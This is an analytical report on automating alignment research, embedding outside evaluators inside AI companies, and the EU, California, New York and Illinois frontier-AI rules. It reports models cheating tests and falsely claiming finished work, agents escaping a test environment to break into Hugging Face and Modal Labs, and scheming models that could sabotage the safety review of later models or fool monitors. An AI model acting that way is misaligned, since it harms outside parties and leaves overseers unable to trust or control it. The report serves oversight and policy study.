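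Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, call assignments like the second "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks lack clear criteria, and people judge the results badly in systematic ways. One example is combining evidence whose errors are related. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

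$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can recognize all three tests and behave well in each. The chance of missing it becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

which is about 50 times higher, although each test may have been done well. An agent that overlooked the connection would produce a much more reassuring report, and a reviewer could easily overlook it too.

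Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI's mistakes will be harder to find, partly because training rewards models for work that looks right to people, which leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Many copies of one model may share an error, so agreement between them is little evidence that they are right. Some models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

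Capability research also involves difficult judgments, but a bad one usually leads to a disappointing model, and the team can try again. This difference from safety research is the strongest reason to expect automation to help capabilities more.

Carlsmith is more optimistic because a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Researchers can test a claim about a model by running another experiment, even if no single number is decisive. The harder part is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as judging a safety argument that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith proposes automating the experiments first, then using them to find out which methods help people check work they can't judge alone. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, working with the model, can arrive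 at those results.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. A method that works on string theory might fail on a safety assessment, and nobody could check directly whether it had. They also point out that existing ways of breaking a hard judgment into easier ones don't solve the problem of related errors. The experiments so far can't settle this disagreement, because they all tested cases where checking is possible.

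Deciding what to measure is part of the difficulty. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research and considers it often the hardest part of experimental work. In the August study, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks before the agents began.

### Objections and replies

Some critics worry mainly that automated researchers will game their scores. Secret benchmarks, isolated test data and monitoring seem to work reasonably well against current agents on tasks of this kind. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation itself. Anthropic's monitor also relied on agents revealing their intentions in written reasoning, which future models may do less.

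It is harder to answer the worry that an untrustworthy model might help to approve its successor. If the first model in such a chain sabotages the research, every later assessment could inherit the damage. Carlsmith gives three possible replies:

1. The first models able to do this research may not be scheming, particularly if they resemble today's models.
2. If they are, researchers may be able to detect and prevent it.
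3. Failing that, people could still use research from a scheming model if they can check the work thoroughly and keep the model from doing harm in other ways.

Carlsmith calls the third option scary and would want it to be temporary. It is also much more plausible for experiments with a score than for safety assessments. Safety assessments depend on auditing, and an auditor that finds only one of three open saboteurs without human help isn't reliable enough to use for them.

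The last objection is that the same tools will speed up capability work more, so safety research will fall further behind even as it accelerates. Carlsmith replies that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers' use of AI adds little. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments, and commercial pressure to automate other work that is hard to check should produce methods that safety researchers can borrow.

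These replies give better reasons to do automated safety research than to expect it to keep up. Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, and each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the independent researcher frmsaul (2026) notes that companies already sell training tasks for automating AI development, and urges the safety community to build more benchmarks of its own. Those benchmarks would help with the kind of work agents already do well and give people more time for the rest.

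Carlsmith doesn't expect automation to remove the need to slow down. Automated safety researchers need computing power, good data and people to check their work, and a company could fail to provide any of these. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush through the safety work while capabilities are accelerating, even if the automated researchers are good.

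## Evaluators working inside the companies

Outsiders have difficulty assessing a company that uses AI for its research and more AI to check the results. Outside testers can offer a second opinion, but until 2026 most saw a new model only shortly before the public did. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work in their offices.

### Testing just before release

Companies usually gave an outside group early access to a model, let the group run its own tests, and summarized the findings at release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the subjects tested included long periods of independent work, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates testers with funding or cheaper computing power regardless of their conclusions, and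 reviews their drafts to keep out proprietary or risky information.

Some of these tests came late or were rushed. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's 2024 safety report on that model, says that METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, assessed the model after its text version was public. In 2025 METR reported that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more work to draw out the models' abilities would have raised their scores.

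OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that testers had received early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. Early checkpoints let testers start sooner, but testers have to repeat the important tests on the final model because further training can change the results.

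By July 2026, some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often shared one connection to a model and quickly hit its usage limit. Costs had also risen. When asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, the evaluation company EquiStamp calculated that it would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

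A usage limit and a short deadline are especially bad for finding rare behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If the limit allows 500 runs a day, a tester has about a 14% chance of seeing the behavior in three days and a 65% chance in three weeks. If the company has records of a million runs from its own training and research, those records should contain about 100 examples. A tester who can search them may learn more than one who gets a few extra weeks with the model, provided the search can detect the behavior.

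### Why the release date is a poor checkpoint

Companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. The models may write code, run experiments and have access to internal computers, so a misaligned model can do harm before any customer sees it. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post quoted by Axios.

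Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who has only the finished model can't find out whether the company monitors all its internal agents, or what it does when a monitor raises an alarm. Records of ordinary work inside the company also help testers assess models that recognize tests, because they show what a model did when nobody was testing it.

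The release date is still a sensible deadline for some safeguards. A filter that stops the public from getting help with biological weapons has to work by the time the public can use the model. But a test just before release is too late for sabotage, theft of the model, or agents that get out of a test environment, because these can happen earlier.

In early 2026, METR tried assessing AI companies on a schedule not tied to model releases, and it intends to repeat the exercise periodically. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. METR still depended heavily on what the companies told it. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear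 in the public one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this during a cybersecurity evaluation, trying to score higher, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A test just before release could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during an earlier evaluation that was meant to make the models safer.

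Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. METR helped investigate, and California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. When Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations, it found transcripts suggesting that models might have had internet access and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic had run those evaluations without the filters and monitoring it uses for public models, although the models still had their safety training. It planned tighter controls on test environments run by outside partners and began talks with METR.

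Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the break-in either. To do so, they would have had to examine the test environment, and a team hired to study a model's honesty might not have looked there. But they could have checked whether OpenAI was watching its agents during tests, which an outside group with access only to the finished model could not do.

In October METR reported that an outside review had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

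### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with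 less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, and gave each of the four organizations a separate task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
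- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training.

The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of OpenAI's assessors.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | About the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
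| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, which for Apollo can include the evidence behind its conclusions |
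| Delay | METR's study of research acceleration came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Funding | No payment | No payment to Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Anthropic's formal power to redact is narrower. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and information about model architecture among the categories the company can redact. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But narrow categories can still cover important evidence, as they did in METR's study of research acceleration.

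The restriction on internal-only models is more serious for Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they find a problem only in that model, the public won't hear about it from them. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the finding would at least reach people who oversee the company.

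### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator things that company documents may leave out, such as which checks people skip or which results worried someone who never wrote a report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

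Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with more people.

Even when a conversation with an employee has been approved, Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may be hard to get elsewhere.

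Employees may also worry about their jobs. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the researchers to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

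Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information was shared. Either way, employees who don't know how much they are allowed to share are likely to say less. Written permission to speak with named evaluators, and protection from punishment for doing so, would help more than general encouragement.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. Banks and AI companies both take risks that can harm people who have no say in their decisions, and much of the evidence about those risks is confidential. A permanent team can also learn how the company works and notice changes sooner than an annual visitor would.

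Embedded evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners. In the United States, the law lets federal examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators can then order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its executives. Embedded evaluators can't compel anyone to answer a question or hand over a document. Transluce, for instance, can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If an evaluator thinks a training run is too dangerous, the company can continue it anyway.

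AI evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners. They can publish much of what they find, while examiners' reports are generally confidential. But publicity is also nearly their only way to put pressure on a company. It works slowly, and it is most effective when customers, investors or lawmakers care about the finding. An examiner with legal powers can deal with a problem privately before it becomes a scandal.

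Bank examiners who have legal powers may not use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix problems they had found. The comparison with bank examiners supports giving AI evaluators stronger rights, but it also suggests that problems can go unfixed if evaluators hesitate to use those rights.

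### Independence

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that if METR were bound by the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw.

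Besides working unpaid, METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These measures address the worry about money well, but they don't address friendships. Strict rules on personal ties would help, but they would also exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

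OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can be trusted.

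In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Six people with good access can now do much more than METR could then, but calling them a regulator would repeat the misunderstanding METR was trying to correct.

### Capacity

The new teams are small for what they have to cover. If all six people on Apollo's pilot work full time, it comes to two person-years of labor. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Teams of this size can examine a few questions closely, but they can't review every training run, test and internal deployment at a company where AI agents work around the clock.

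The models also change while the evaluators work. At METR's November pace, the time horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of about 2.2 over the four months of Apollo's pilot, so an assessment of one training run could be out of date by the time it is published. Findings about monitoring or company procedures should last longer, which is a reason to give evaluators access to the monitoring and procedures as well as to a particular model.

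More money will help. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, for projects that include risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. But suitable people take time to find and train, and the companies compete for the same researchers. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Tests are hard for others to repeat when the evidence never leaves the company.

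Each evaluator with deep access gives attackers another possible route in. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Having evaluators use company laptops and work on site reduces this risk, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a legitimate reason to control how evaluators work. But the same controls can keep evaluators from seeing embarrassing information, so the reasons for each restriction should be open to challenge. Transluce can take such disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

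### Access that a company can withdraw

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get access to private models because companies volunteer it, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this dependence led to the short testing times and limited access. Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't remove this dependence and could increase it, because an evaluator whose research relies on one company's internal data has more to lose if access ends.

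A voluntary promise leaves a company free to decide how much access to give, as OpenAI's program soon showed. Altman had promised "employee-like" access in September, but Transluce wrote in November that the access it received was not comparable. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had started them voluntarily, but he considered Altman's promise unmet.

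In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access and objected to Apollo going public while talks continued. Nightingale judged that the access offered was not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

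Apollo could complain because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't use the right to force OpenAI to open its records, but the right makes it much harder for OpenAI to reduce access quietly. It also protects readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one. If Apollo can examine only part of one training run, finding no subversion there doesn't show whether models attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.

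## Legal deadlines for testing, reporting and review

A company can narrow a voluntary arrangement, as Apollo found at OpenAI, but it can't rewrite a law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, as some federal proposals would. They try to make safety work follow capability in other ways:

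- Periodic review makes a company reconsider its safety rules after a fixed time, even if nothing seems to have changed.
- A change trigger requires a new assessment or report when the company alters a model, so testing speeds up when development does.
- Incident deadlines get information about failures to regulators while they can still act on it.
- Audits bring in an outsider to check whether the company did what it promised.
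- Powers to revise the rules let officials update technical details without waiting for a new law.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes a model is that capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act gives little detail on how they should do so.

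The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety and security rules. Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

| Duty under the code | When it applies |
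| --- | --- |
| Light, mostly automated tests | At trigger points the company chooses, throughout development and use |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again whenever the report below needs an update |
| Model Report to the EU's AI Office | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | When the safety argument may no longer hold, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
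| Review of the safety framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the framework may have become inadequate |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

The code doesn't say how often the light tests must happen. A company could schedule them by time, training computation, new tools or wider access, and it must justify its choice. Anthropic's old fourfold trigger would comply, but a much looser one might too.

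The rules on full assessments are stricter. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. After a serious incident, or when a significantly better way of testing becomes available, the company may also have to reassess the model and update the report, even if the model hasn't changed. This is sensible because earlier tests may have failed to draw out the model's full capabilities or been too easy to measure them.

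Samwald and colleagues also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, while some outside testers had only days in the summer of 2026. Outside evaluation is mandatory unless the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, or the model is similar enough to one the company has already assessed.

### Forecasts of future capability

A company that signs the code must divide most risks into tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions. Each Model Report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends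 to add.

These forecasts could help a lot with safeguards that take a long time to build. Suppose a company needs nine months to improve its security and sees a 40% chance of reaching the next tier within that time. If it starts only when a test shows that a model has reached the tier, the security will be nine months late. The code addresses this by requiring a company to act before proceeding if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

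The AI Office gets the unredacted forecasts and can compare them with what happens later. But the public may see only a summary, and when the company has to act still depends on which risks it considers acceptable.

### Models similar to earlier ones

Fully assessing every minor model would waste testers' time, so the code lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

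The company can skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly update if the new model meets three conditions. The model can't create a materially different way for harm to happen. Any gain on relevant benchmarks must be negligible, or minor with no material added risk. The model also can't have other known differences that materially raise the risk. The company must still assess the model before release, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

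Saturation weakens the benchmark condition. If the reference model scores 97% on a test and the new one scores 97.5%, they look about equally capable even if the new one can do much harder work. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which should exclude such a test, but the company first decides whether a test qualifies. If the reference model later turns out not to have been safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the assessments it skipped. At METR's November pace, the time horizon of the best models would more than triple in that time.

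### Who has signed, and how enforcement stands

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list.

The Commission gave companies a year to adapt. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

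The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released voluntarily were insufficient.

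In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By December 6 it was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

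Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. But the Commission says the code adds no obligations to those in the Act, so signing it may not extend a developer's obligations to pre-release testing. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on the market.

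This is a large gap in a law meant to keep pace with AI capabilities. A company is usually still testing its newest models, and the July break-in showed that testing itself can harm outsiders.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

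Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

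| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar thresholds |
| Review cycle | Framework at least once a year | Framework at least once a year | Framework at least once a year |
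| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
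| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois's framework rules also take effect later than most of the law. Large developers will probably have a framework by then, because California already requires one.

Illinois's audits could expose a company that ignores its own policy, but because the company writes that policy, an auditor might find full compliance with one that requires very little. To avoid this problem, the EU's code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, though someone still has to decide what that term means.

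The state penalties are small for the companies they cover. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 3%. A state lawsuit may hurt a company more by damaging its reputation than through the fine itself.

### One model under all four sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028 a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a frontier model large enough for all these rules to apply. The company has signed the EU code. It uses the model internally in March, releases it in June and gives it better tools and more training in October. Later that month, the company discovers that the upgraded model has broken into another firm's servers while working for a customer. The next table assumes that the rules haven't changed by then.

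| Date | Event | EU code | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | Staff begin using an internal version | Light tests at the company's trigger points; framework final at least two weeks before release | Regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use in California and Illinois |
| June 1 | Public release | Full assessment, outside evaluation and Model Report | Public report on the model |
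| October 1 | Major upgrade | New full assessment and updated report before customers get it | New public report if the change is substantial |
| October 20 | Company discovers the break-in | First report by October 25, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem | Reports by October 23 in New York and Illinois and by November 4 in California, if the incident meets the legal definition |

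With only a six-month schedule, the company wouldn't have had to update its report to cover the October upgrade until December 1, two months after customers got a considerably more capable model. The change trigger requires the company to assess the upgrade before releasing it.

The state deadlines may not apply to the break-in. Under California's definition, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that caused another company to lose money and data would probably not qualify under either provision. Illinois closely follows California's definitions, so it may have the same gap.

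Even when an incident must be reported, New York's 72-hour reporting period may start late. According to Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the period begins when a company determines that a critical incident has occurred. A company that investigates for three weeks before reaching that conclusion could still report on time. The EU code, by contrast, requires a report when there is a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved.

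If the break-in had happened in April, during internal testing, the company could have argued that it didn't owe the EU a report. The state laws cover internal use more explicitly. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. California requires summaries every three months by default, although a company can propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover known risks, so they are much less informative than a report on something that went wrong.

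### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether companies obey these rules. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect. California's has been in force for eleven months, but the state doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may reveal more about the company's safeguards, but it won't show how well the rest of the industry complies.

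The EU has been enforcing its rules for only four months, and the start has been awkward. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came late or didn't reach Parliament.

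The Commission's requests for more information suggest that it isn't accepting the companies' first answers, but it's less clear whether it can check the later ones.

### Regulators' staff and skills

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 people when enforcement began. In September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people and that staff and budget shortages had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of working in ways unsuited to the pace of change.

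Thirty-six people is a small team, but it could do useful work. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about half a person-year. If the unit did two such studies a year at each of ten companies, that would take

$$10 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 10$$

person-years, or a bit more than a quarter of its staff time. The rest of the unit would have to read reports, follow up on incidents and complaints, run its own tests and deal with the companies' lawyers. It would also need people as skilled as METR's, whom AI companies can pay far more than a public body can.

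Eight research groups and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Another open letter, which Uuk summarizes, urged the EU to develop ways to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, because the EU's most demanding rules depend on what companies themselves declare.

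In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that better access won't be enough. Companies decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so the AI Office could see how each company had made them. This would be cheap and would make companies easier to compare, although a small team would still have to judge whether the choices were good. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Unlike today's embedded evaluators, these teams could have legal powers.

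The states may have even less expertise. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Charges on large developers will help pay for the office, which should protect it somewhat from budget cuts. In Illinois, incident reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Neither seems likely to have staff who can evaluate a frontier model, so much will depend on whom they hire.

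### Do fixed rules go out of date?

Critics of AI legislation argue that any rule will be obsolete by the time it takes effect. New York's timetable gives them some support. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 and a half months before its start date. At METR's November pace, the time horizon of the best models would grow in that time by a factor of

$$2^{18.5/3.6} \approx 35$$

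Legal thresholds based on technology are especially prone to becoming outdated. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations misses models that improve without more training computation, and it can cover models that have become ordinary. New York's switch to revenue solves part of this problem, but it could exempt a new company with a dangerous model and no sales.

The usual reply is that a law should set lasting duties and leave the technical standards to a document that officials can revise. A duty to assess a changed model before release is as relevant to a model with a 27-hour time horizon as to one with a one-hour horizon. The AI Act combines such duties with the more detailed code, and the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so this part of the definition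 changes as the technology advances.

Revision can still be slow. The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years. At the pace METR has measured, the time horizon would grow 100-fold in that period. The office can update the code sooner, but that takes staff. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

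Samwald and colleagues reduced the need to revise the code by using phrases such as "state of the art" and "appropriate". A company that signed it in 2025 can't defend using a 2025 test in 2028 if much better ones exist. These phrases are harder to enforce than numbers, though. Anyone can see that a company reported an incident on day 20 instead of day 15, but it takes experts to show that its testing fell short of the state of the art.

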